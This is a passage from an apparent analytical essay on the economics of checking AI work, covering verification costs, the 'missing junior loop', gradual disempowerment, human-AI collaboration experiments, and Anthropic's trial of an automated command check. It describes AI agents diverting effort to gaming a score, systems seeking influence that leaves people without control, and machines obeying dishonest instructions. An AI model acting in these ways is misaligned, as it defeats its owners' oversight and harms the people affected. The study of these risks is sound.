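The result reverses if the buyers bear the harm themselves and can tell which firm reviews. The cheap service then costs them $46 ($34 plus $12 of harm) and the reviewed service costs them $40, so the careful firm wins. The careless firm can win only if the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, as when an employer buys software that wrongly rejects job applicants, or if the buyer can't tell real review from nominal review.

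Firms that rent the same AI model might also stop checking its work at about the same time. Huang and colleagues describe a sudden switch to unchecked work in one worker, and the same switch could happen at all of a supplier's customers after an upgrade.

*The AI Layoff Trap (2026)* describes an externality that would exist even if the machines made no errors. A firm that automates a job saves the wage, but the displaced worker then spends less, and most of the lost sales are other firms' sales. Each firm ignores that part of the loss, so together they automate too much. The paper argues, without modeling it formally, that price competition would change the size of the effect but not remove it. The effect depends on displaced workers losing income, so it disappears if they soon find work that pays as well.

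### A falling cost and a slow one

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu carry the argument from a single firm to a whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

wage × feedback time ÷ experience.

Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, from milliseconds for a coding error to years for a bad investment. A long wait makes verification expensive even if the check itself is quick, because the person who approved the decision has to answer for it until the result comes in. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can often foresee the result.

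A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the wage, and it can afford to check the work when checking costs less than its budget for checking. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

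Suppose machines are cheaper than people at 30% of tasks, firms can afford to check half of all tasks, and the two are unrelated. Then 15% of all tasks are done by machines and cost too much for firms to check. In the simplest version of the model, doubling computing power doubles the share of tasks at which machines are cheaper to 60%, so the unchecked share rises to 30%. If experience also halves, and feedback times are evenly spread, firms can afford to check only a quarter of tasks, and the unchecked share rises to 45%.

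Catalini and colleagues expect experience to fall because people acquire it through the routine work that machines take over first. They call this the missing junior loop. In the core model, the long-run stock of experience is time spent on routine work plus time spent on deliberate practice, divided by the rate of forgetting. If people spend 10% of their time on practice and automation cuts their routine work from 40% of their time to 10%, experience eventually falls by 60% and every check costs two and a half times as much. To prevent this, people would have to spend 40% of their time practising, and someone would have to pay them for it. As early evidence, the paper cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, though this measures jobs and the loss of skill would come later.

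Senior staff face what the paper calls the codifier's curse. When an expert corrects a machine, the firm can train the next model on the record of that correction. Experts as a group might do better to withhold what they know, but an expert who refuses loses the fee to a colleague who accepts, so each sells the knowledge that makes them hard to replace.

Last, the firm chooses how much to spend on checking. As in the $10 example, this budget shrinks towards zero as the firm's share of the harm does. It is then rational for the firm to deploy agents without checking their work. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality because the faulty work passes for good work until it fails. Their examples include software that passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability, and a fund that earns steady returns by taking on rare but ruinous risks. They measure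 the harm as the share of agents' work that departs from what people intended, times the share nobody verifies, times the amount of work. If 5% of 1,000 units of work goes astray and people verify half of the work, 25 units of bad work go undetected. Official output includes those 25 units, so an economy could appear to boom while producing less and less of what people want.

### Which steps are assumptions

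The paper describes the gap between what machines can do and what people can check as bound to widen for structural reasons. That conclusion depends a good deal on the model's assumptions.

Catalini and colleagues assume in their model that routine human work shrinks as machines spread. This may well happen, but earlier waves of automation also created new tasks, and new tasks can train juniors too. They also take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. The wage is part of the cost to verify, so checking would get cheaper if automation pushed wages down and more expensive if experienced checkers became scarce. They think the second outcome is more likely for expert work, but they only sketch that part of the argument.

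The formula also allows feedback times to fall. Better logs, simulations and monitoring tools, which the paper recommends, could all shorten them. If feedback times had halved when computing power doubled in the example above, firms could have afforded to check every task. The unchecked share would then have fallen from 15% to zero, even as machines' share of tasks rose from 30% to 60%. The result depends on whether the cost of automation or the cost of checking falls faster, and the model includes no measurements of either.

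If a second machine does the checking, the paper adds a penalty for the blind spots the two share, and it assumes the penalty is large. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* explains that such failures would be hard to notice because agents with the same flaw all reach the same wrong answer with high confidence, which looks like corroboration. This worry is reasonable for two copies of one model, but much weaker when the checker works differently, as when ordinary software confirms that a payment is within the policy limit.

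The codifier's curse is outside the core model. Records of experts' corrections help to train a replacement, but they also help the next checker see where the machine tends to go wrong, which is why the paper recommends collecting them. Their net effect on oversight could therefore be positive or negative.

The model's measure of the gap is also flawed. It subtracts the share of tasks that people can afford to check from the share that machines can do cheaply. At the start of the example, that is 30% minus 50%, or minus 20 points, even though machines already do 15% of tasks unchecked. The paper acknowledges that the subtraction can mislead in this way and uses the gap as a rough gauge. But its equation for how far agents drift from human intentions counts only positive gaps, so it would show no drift pressure at this point.

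None of these objections removes the incentive to skip checks, which exists whenever a firm bears too little of the harm, but that incentive may not lead to unchecked deployment. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) proposes that high verification costs hold back one kind of adoption, in which an organisation assembles a service from several suppliers' components instead of buying it from one integrated provider. Agents make the assembly cheap, but someone must still be able to defend the result. An accounting firm that has to justify every figure might therefore decline a cheap tool that a publisher of throwaway web articles would adopt. Better evaluation tools should weaken this effect, according to the theory, but they would also make adoption less risky.

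### Whether prices can restrain the machines

Firms might also lose money when their AI agents misbehave, which gives the market some power to correct the problem. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models how much the market can correct. Gabor Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents that pursue both the firm's profit and a score the owner does not value, such as a pass on an evaluation earned without solving the problem behind it. Capacity used for the score is lost to production. As agents across the economy divert more capacity this way, a common loss that destroys part of every firm's output becomes more likely.

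Falling wages partly limit diversion. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, and because profit is part of the agents' objective, they move some capacity back into production. The common risk of disaster weakens this effect, because a disaster could destroy part of the profits without changing the score, which makes the score relatively more attractive. The same economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

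When every firm spends more on checking, more useful AI work gets done, wages rise, and profit per unit falls, which partly undoes the gain, so more checking does not necessarily help. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to checking does better, because it cuts diversion without reducing useful production. The market can build too much AI in the one-sector version of the model, but in a two-sector example it builds too little in one of the sectors.

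Pinter had no data on diversion and asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their twelve sets of central values imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and that the shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. These figures are reassuring but weak evidence, because low diversion was largely an input and the models were themselves systems of the kind under study. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%.

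### Institutions that no longer need people

In all these models, voters, courts and owners remain in place to correct the market. A broader argument is that automation may weaken them too.

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in progress, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. Each change makes business sense but removes one of the ways the company served what people want.

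In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue what people can measure than what they want. A police force that aims to reduce reported crime, for example, can succeed by suppressing complaints. People can correct such a target for a while, but as the system grows more complex, the corrections come to depend on machines that also pursue measurable targets. Leaders may eventually find that "despite their nominal authority they don't actually have control" of their institutions, which would be nominal review on the scale of a state. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for some time.

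In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, who works on the existential risks of AI, tells a story about competition in three versions. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. In the third, governments demand detailed reports from automated companies, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and the stricter ones relent or fall behind. Every version ends with a "production web" of companies that trade mostly with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Critch concludes that fixing or closing one company would not be enough, because competition would push another into its place. The reluctant firm in the $36 market is in the same position. He also expects competition law to help little, because it is meant to prevent harm to consumers,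 who in the story get ever cheaper goods.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend these arguments to society's main systems. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over those systems through incremental AI progress alone, even if no AI is hostile.

Institutions that depend on people have a reason to treat them well. A government that lives on income tax needs people who earn incomes, so it benefits from keeping them healthy and educated. An army needs soldiers who will obey, which limits what a general can order. Officials who are told to apply an unlawful rule can refuse or go to the press. If machines bring in the revenue and do the work of soldiers and officials, an institution can neglect people with much less harm to itself. Citizens would still have votes and legal rights, but they would rely on largely automated agencies to honour them. These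 effects could also compound, because a firm that grows rich through automation can lobby for rules that favour more of it, while people who have lost their wages have less to spend on opposing it.

Institutions also have reasons to serve people whose work they don't depend on, though. Many governments spend heavily on children and pensioners, who do little paid work. Votes, law and affection evidently matter too, but nobody knows whether they would matter as much if most adults did as little paid work as pensioners do.

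Alexander raised another objection to his own story. The first companies existed to sell to people, later ones to sell to those companies, and all shares ultimately belong to someone. An economy that served nobody would have to arise by accident, for instance if a steel mine and a maker of mining robots came to trade only with each other. Alexander still worried that small losses of purpose could add up along a long supply chain. If each of 100 layers kept 99% of the purpose of the layer before it, only 37% of the original purpose would remain.

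Competition alone does not determine whether people lose out either. A fully automated company that faithfully serves its shareholders can produce as efficiently as one that does not, and its profits still go to people. People in general lose out only if the machines' aims differ from the owners' or many people own nothing. Alexander's suggestion of giving every citizen some shares would deal with the lack of ownership but not the difference in aims. Christiano is more worried about the aims, and thinks it very plausible that training will by default produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. No economic model can establish this, because it is a claim about how machine learning works.

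*Why do we need social singularity?*, a reply from August 2026, finds that the gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption, because people who see their influence shrinking may strike, sue or vote for restrictions while they still can, and a few expensive failures could slow adoption even without political action. Critch would answer that a country that slows down falls behind, which is plausible if one country slows down alone but less so if many do it together.

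### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping its control, and reject the idea that it calls for radically new institutions. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing it into products, and spreading those products through the economy. The last stage is the slowest, because organisations have to rearrange their work, and in safety-critical fields regulators and professional caution slow it further. They expect the full effects to take decades, which would leave existing institutions time to adapt.

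Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use coding to illustrate the distinction. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals building simple apps are early adoption. A high score for the model does not show that the editor is useful, let alone that firms have changed how they work. The quality of new models therefore neither confirms nor refutes the thesis. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) expresses puzzlement at readers who came round to its view only because GPT-5 had disappointed them. Evidence about how organisations use AI would be a better test.

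The essay *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. The objection is somewhat persuasive here, because slow adoption is a much better answer to fears of a sudden takeover than to the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is itself gradual. Slow adoption gives people time to respond but doesn't ensure that they will.

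Caution also varies with the kind of decision. A hospital will hesitate before it lets a machine choose operations, because one death can ruin it. An insurer has much less reason to hesitate over small claims, and Allianz already pays about half of its German pet claims automatically. Firms may therefore automate soonest the decisions where each error is too small for anyone to pursue, which are also the decisions where the firm bears the smallest share of the harm. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against the harms of present systems, such as misinformation and labour displacement.

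Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger argument that a firm can control its systems without approving each decision. The firm wants them to work, and customers, insurers and courts give it further reasons to keep them under control. Its tools include audits, monitoring, limits on what a system may access, and automatic shutdown when something looks wrong. For example, an insurer could cap each automatic payment and halt the system if refusals doubled overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work.

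These cheaper controls change the result of the $10 example. Suppose the firm reviews one case in 20, at an average cost of $0.50 a case, and that this halves the harm to $8 because staff notice recurring faults and have them fixed. Society's total cost is then $8.50 a case, compared with $10 under full review and $16 under none. The firm, which bears a quarter of the harm, pays $2.50 under sampling, $10 under full review and $4 under none. It will therefore choose sampling without being required to, and here that is also the best choice for society. Sampling saves the firm money as long as it prevents more than $2 of harm a case.

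Sampling can find a fault that wrongly refuses thousands of claims, and the firm can then reopen those claims and pay. It does little about a rare error that kills someone, because the next sample comes too late. Payment caps and shutdown rules guard against overpaying more readily than against wrongly refusing customers, which saves the insurer money. Someone must also recognise the faults in the sampled cases, so the firm still needs people who know how to decide a claim, even if machines now decide most of them.

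## Experiments on people who check machine decisions

The examples so far assumed that a human reviewer catches a certain share of the machine's errors, half in one example and all in another. Experiments can measure that share because the researchers know the right answers and control who sees the machine's output.

### The person, the machine and the pair

A complete experiment compares three scores on the same task: people alone, the machine alone, and people who see the machine's output before they decide. The person and machine together show augmentation if they beat the person alone, and synergy if they also beat the machine alone. An insurer that the law requires to keep a person in the decision should look for augmentation, but one that is free to choose should look for synergy, because without it either the person or the machine alone would do at least as well.

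Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people had to pick out fake hotel reviews. People with the AI's advice were right 69% of the time, which was better than people alone (55%) but worse than the AI alone (73%). In the same set-up, people also classified pictures of birds with advice from an AI that was also right 73% of the time. They got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination did better than either people or the AI alone.

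Experiments measure performance in different units, such as correct answers or minutes per task. To pool them, researchers convert each result into a common measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average of the pair − average of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

The baseline for augmentation is the person alone, and the baseline for synergy is the person alone or the AI alone, whichever does better. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. J is a correction just below 1 that matters only in small samples. If people average 70 points alone and 75 with AI, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about (75 − 70) / 10, or 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. Its practical importance depends on the task, since the same g could represent a few typing errors or a few missed tumours.

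### Two meta-analyses, one pattern

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that predicted or classified things. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

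An October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different experiments. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the pattern is the same even though the machines are more capable. On average, people working with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two does better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

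The synergy figure is much less secure than the augmentation figure. Most experimenters never tested the AI alone, so only 171 results from 54 experiments bear on synergy, and those experiments may be unusual. Without eight outlying ones, the shortfall shrinks to −0.20. The augmentation figure has a problem too, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, as one would expect if small experiments with disappointing results tended to go unpublished. Results also vary so widely between experiments that neither average is much use for predicting what would happen in a particular workplace.

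The synergy baseline is also demanding, because it is the score of whichever did better in the experiment, the person alone or the machine alone. A firm has to choose before it knows which will do better. When the two scores are close, the higher one is also partly due to luck. A slightly negative g therefore doesn't make the pair a bad choice for a firm that is unsure whether the person or the machine is better.

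The update is itself an example of taking people out of decisions. AI agents searched for papers, screened 15,495 records and extracted the numbers, with little human involvement. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, as did a model from a rival developer. The model agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check and warn that models from different developers may still make similar errors.

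### Who is better alone, and who does what

In the 2024 data, pairing people with an AI achieved synergy when the people were better alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better alone, the pair did clearly worse than the AI by itself (g = −0.54).

Part of the explanation is how often one is right when the other is wrong. If the AI and the person make unrelated errors on 100 hotel reviews, only the AI is right on about 33 and only the person on about 15. The person therefore has more than twice as many chances to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. On 100 bird pictures, only the AI is right on about 14 and only the person on about 22, so intervening is more likely to help. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust themselves.

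In the 2026 data, AI raised people's performance by a wide margin on tasks where the AI alone did better than people alone, but not on tasks where people alone did better. Combined with the earlier result, this is awkward for an employer, because staff gain most from the machine's advice on the tasks where the machine would do even better without them, at least on what the experiment measured.

Explanations seem to help more than they used to. In 2024, whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to performance, but in the update people gained more when it did. This is encouraging for anyone worried about opacity, but explanations make people better at checking only when they show where a recommendation is weak. They can also improve performance by persuading people to accept a machine that is usually right.

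Dividing the work between person and machine may matter more. In nearly all the older experiments, each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to establish anything. In the update, experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains over people alone and better synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested many features one at a time and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

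*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested one way of dividing work between people and an AI, in which each decides some of the cases. Participants judged online whether statements were true, and the AI gave each statement a probability x of being true. If those probabilities are accurate, following the AI gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so at x = 0.95 it is right 95% of the time. The researchers measured how often people were right when they saw each value of x, and called this V(x). The AI should decide the cases where following it has a higher chance of being right than V(x), and people should decide the rest.

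When the AI was confident, people who saw its prediction did worse than the AI alone, so the best policy was to automate those cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. This policy beat full automation. On the uncertain cases, people did almost no better when shown the AI's probability than they did unaided. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI rather than having both work on the same case.

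In the model of Athey and colleagues, a better machine makes people work less. Participants in the experiment did put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the drop was so small that hiding the AI's confidence from them would not have helped. They erred mainly by trusting their own information too much.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, and then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model two years later. With the newer model, the best policy would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The participants were untrained, and experts with information the machine lacks might help more. The policy, like any threshold that sends only some cases to people, relies on the AI's confidence being accurate.

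### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises two radiology experiments that appear to contradict each other. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was roughly 80%, but it fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. Experience reduced this automation bias but did not remove it.

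In the other, by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. They also wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. A shadow on the scan that worries the radiologist has probably also raised the AI's estimate, so treating the two as separate evidence counts the shadow twice. Moehring told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that developers could train AI to focus on information people aren't already using. Such an AI might be less accurate alone but help people make better decisions.

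The same reader can make both mistakes. Imagine a yes-or-no question about 100 scans, with a machine that is right on 90, a radiologist who is right on 80, and unrelated errors. They disagree on 26 scans. The machine is right on 18 of those and the radiologist on 8. If the radiologist cannot tell which are which and sides with the machine in 70% of disagreements, the results are as follows:

| | Machine alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with machine |
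|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all 100 scans | 90 | 80 | 87 |
| Right on the 10 scans the machine gets wrong | 0 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Right on the 90 scans the machine gets right | 90 | 72 | 84.6 |

On the scans the machine gets wrong, the radiologist's accuracy falls from 80% to 24%, much as in the mammogram experiment. On the scans it gets right, the radiologist still rejects 5.4 correct answers, so the pair does worse than the machine alone. Telling the radiologist to trust the machine less would lead them to get more of the 8 right but more of the 18 wrong, and telling them to trust it more would do the opposite. Changing their general level of trust wouldn't fix the underlying problem, which is that they can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

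Doctors with access to a chatbot showed the same shortfall and mostly did not use its better answers. In an experiment by Goh and colleagues (2024), which Margondai and colleagues also report, physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested whether a better machine makes people careless. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job, and randomly assigned them one of three AIs of different quality or no AI. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* gives the AIs' accuracy as about 99%, 85% and 75%. The recruiters knew which kind they had. They had to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested the applicants' maths, so each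 one had a right answer.

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept its choice automatically than those with better AI. They also judged applicants more accurately than recruiters with the 85% AI, and improved as they went along. The difference came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

Dell'Acqua's model shows how this could happen. A recruiter can either spend effort C to find the right answer for certain or rely on the machine's estimate. Checking is worthwhile only when the machine leaves enough doubt, that is, when the estimated probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise machine gives more candidates estimates outside that range. Recruiters don't check those candidates, although the machine is still occasionally wrong about them.

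The effect in the model can be small. If half the candidates are good and checking takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of a right decision, the recruiter ends up 99.0% accurate with a machine that is 75% accurate, 98.4% with an 85% machine and 99.8% with a 99% machine. The recruiter does worst with the 85% machine, but only slightly. These scores are so high because, in the model, a recruiter who makes the effort to check is never wrong.

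Real recruiters' results were far from that. In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Collins (2024) calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI, and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The two AI groups differed more clearly on a measure that also took the recruiters' confidence into account. Collins suspects that the accuracy result would not replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. He also points out that the recruiters read different descriptions of the two AIs, with phrases such as "very well" for one and "well" for the other, and that this wording may have affected them.

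His figures also complicate the idea of falling asleep at the wheel. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have scored 85%. Recruiters with the better AI scored 74.4%, so they must have overridden at least one recommendation in ten, mostly wrongly, even though they put in less effort. Collins concludes that firms should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one, which is fair if a firm only wants them to predict a maths score. Real hiring involves other things, and most of those have no known right answer to check against.

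### One dangerous command in each session

All these experiments concern advice. With an AI agent, the person usually has to approve an action. The largest experiment on such approvals comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a second AI system checks each action instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial that compared this check with checks by people.

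A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

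The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. The remaining combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automated check allowed** | 6 | 110 |

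Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5%, while the automated check's performance stayed the same. This fits Bainbridge's point that people cannot watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to approve from the start, in which case tiredness would explain only part of the fall.

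The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. The testers knew the project was a dummy and had nothing of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read a command before approving it. A programmer who could lose their own work might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Outside the trial, users approve nearly all such requests.

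Each session had only one planted command, so the trial measured each tester's attention at a single moment. It could not show whether a tester who approved one dangerous command would have caught the next, or learned from the mistake. The vendor had also hired the testers to code, and did not tell them that the trial was testing whether they caught dangerous commands. The 13.6% therefore measures how often people catch such commands when checking interrupts their work. People whose job is to check, and who are paid for each catch, might do much better, but employing them would add to the cost.

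Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the trial in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and auto mode lets its agent work for longer without interruption. The automated check is designed to block destructive commands, so testing it on clearly dangerous ones favours it. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the trial either, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. These limitations could not plausibly explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the gap could be much smaller for commands whose harm only the project's owner would recognise.

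### What average accuracy leaves out

In most of the experiments where the machine was stronger, people made the decisions worse on average, but average accuracy counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about radiology and bail, where a rare mistake can be extremely harmful. They note that keeping people in the process may be worthwhile even when the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, provided people reduce the number of rare but very bad errors.

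In the radiology example above, the radiologist corrects 2.4 of the machine's errors and introduces 5.4 new ones, which makes the pair three points less accurate than the machine alone. But the pair still does less harm if each corrected error would have been more than 2.25 times as harmful as each new one. That is quite possible if the corrected errors are missed cancers and the new ones are unnecessary follow-up scans. If instead the radiologist prevents unnecessary scans but dismisses cancers that the machine had found, taking the radiologist out is even more urgent than it would seem from accuracy alone.

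Anthropic's trial counted only dangerous commands, which comes closer to measuring what matters. Its result depends on how often such commands occur, and the trial fixed that at one per session. If instead one command in 10,000 were dangerous, a programmer cost $50 an hour, and reading a request took five seconds, each reading would cost about 7 cents. With no automated check, a person who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands would stop about one per 74,000 requests, at a cost of roughly $5,100. Deleting a company's customer records could easily cost more, so even this poor check could be worth having if there were no other.

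A person adds much less once the automated check is in place. The two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only 6 more than the automated check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the automated check let through, less than half their usual rate, so they did not make up for its weaknesses. Under the same assumptions, stopping one more dangerous command by having a person read every command would cost about $120,000. If people reviewed only a category in which one command in 100 is dangerous, the cost would fall to about $1,200. This fits Anthropic's advice that users should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

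A 13.6% catch rate therefore shows that routine human approval is a weak safeguard. That is a reason to add a better check, not to go without one. The trial compared human approval with a machine built for checking, and the machine did better.

Ordinary experiments have little chance of measuring rare errors. If a machine makes no serious error in 1,000 independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. An insurer with a million claims a year could then face about 3,000 serious errors a year, even though the experiment found none. Planting errors avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of error that researchers think to plant.

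### Several machines in place of several people

If a machine can check better than a person, a firm could use several machines as a panel. Scientific peer review, in which experts criticise a paper before a journal publishes it, is a good test of this. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI models.

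The AI reviewers did well individually but much worse as a panel. The scientists rated 60.0% of the criticisms from the best model, GPT-5.2, as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. On the 53 papers with complete data, three AI reviewers raised an average of 3.1 distinct issues per paper, while three people raised 11.5. An issue was distinct if nobody else on the panel raised it. Counting only distinct issues that met all three standards, the averages were 1.8 and 3.9.

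Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because each AI reviewer could raise at most five points and people could raise as many as they liked. Much of the rest comes from overlap, since only about 24% of the AI panel's points were distinct, compared with 45% of the human panel's. An editor who compared reviewers individually might well have given all three places to AI and received half as many useful distinct points as from three people. A panel of two people and one AI matched three people on useful distinct points and gave the author 17% fewer points to read.

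In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) found the same weakness in a larger panel. Individually, eight AI reviewers from different model families agreed with human reviewers about as well as people agree with each other, but together they scored conference papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The AI reviewers' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. None of six remedies, including a more diverse choice of models, restored independent judgement while improving the scores.

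A standard formula shows why adding more machines helps so little. If n equally good reviewers make errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

reviewers whose errors are unrelated. With ρ = 0.3, eight reviewers are worth 2.6, and even a thousand are worth only 3.3. *An Economy of AI Agents* predicted that agents' errors would be more correlated than people's, and in peer review that now seems to be true.

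The catch rates in peer review are also well below the 89% in Anthropic's trial. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one flaw in the methods or statistics of each of 200 published articles, and four AI models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. The same models recommended major revision or rejection in about three-quarters of their reviews of the original articles, which had already passed review at leading journals. Success at one kind of check doesn't predict success at another, because a destructive command is much easier to recognise than a subtle statistical error.

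King and Worthington (2026), however, in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better on every measure they could construct, even against human reviews that editors and authors had considered unusually good. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that the study used one AI to judge another's reviews, and that the former editors who also judged them had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. Even if King and Worthington are right, they compared the quality of reviews, and a panel of excellent reviewers will still let a flaw through if they all miss it.

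### What people ask a machine to do

These experiments assume that the person wants the right answer but may fail to reach it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, published in *Nature*. Their participants rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they could hand the reporting to a machine by choosing a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, fewer than one in five were honest.

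Participants who chose profit as the goal left the details to the machine and never had to tell it to lie, which seems to have made cheating easier to live with. Opacity may therefore be convenient for the people who instruct a system. A manager who asks a claims system to reduce payouts and never checks how it does so is in much the same position.

The researchers also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either other people or AI models to carry out. Participants did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But when the instructions were fully dishonest, the machines were far more likely than people to obey. The human agents often refused, even though obeying would have earned them money. Accuracy tests don't measure such refusals, and an organisation loses that protection when it replaces its staff. Explicit prohibitions written for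 the specific task made the machines cheat less but usually did not stop them.

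## Tests of whether a system's makers can explain its decisions

Knowing the reason behind each decision might help people who check a machine tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Suppose an insurer's system refuses the Adelaide claim for spoiled food. The engineers who built the system have the claim, the refusal and every number it computed in between. They still need to know which details of the claim led to the refusal, what change would have reversed it, and which other claims the system will refuse for the same reason. Some laws also give the customer a right to some of this information.

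An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong. Researchers call it faithful if it matches what produced the decision, and the basic test is to change an input and see whether the decision changes as expected. If a system is said to have refused a claim because the customer had recently moved, the same claim from a long-standing address should go through, and a different phone number should make no difference.

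### Models simple enough to read

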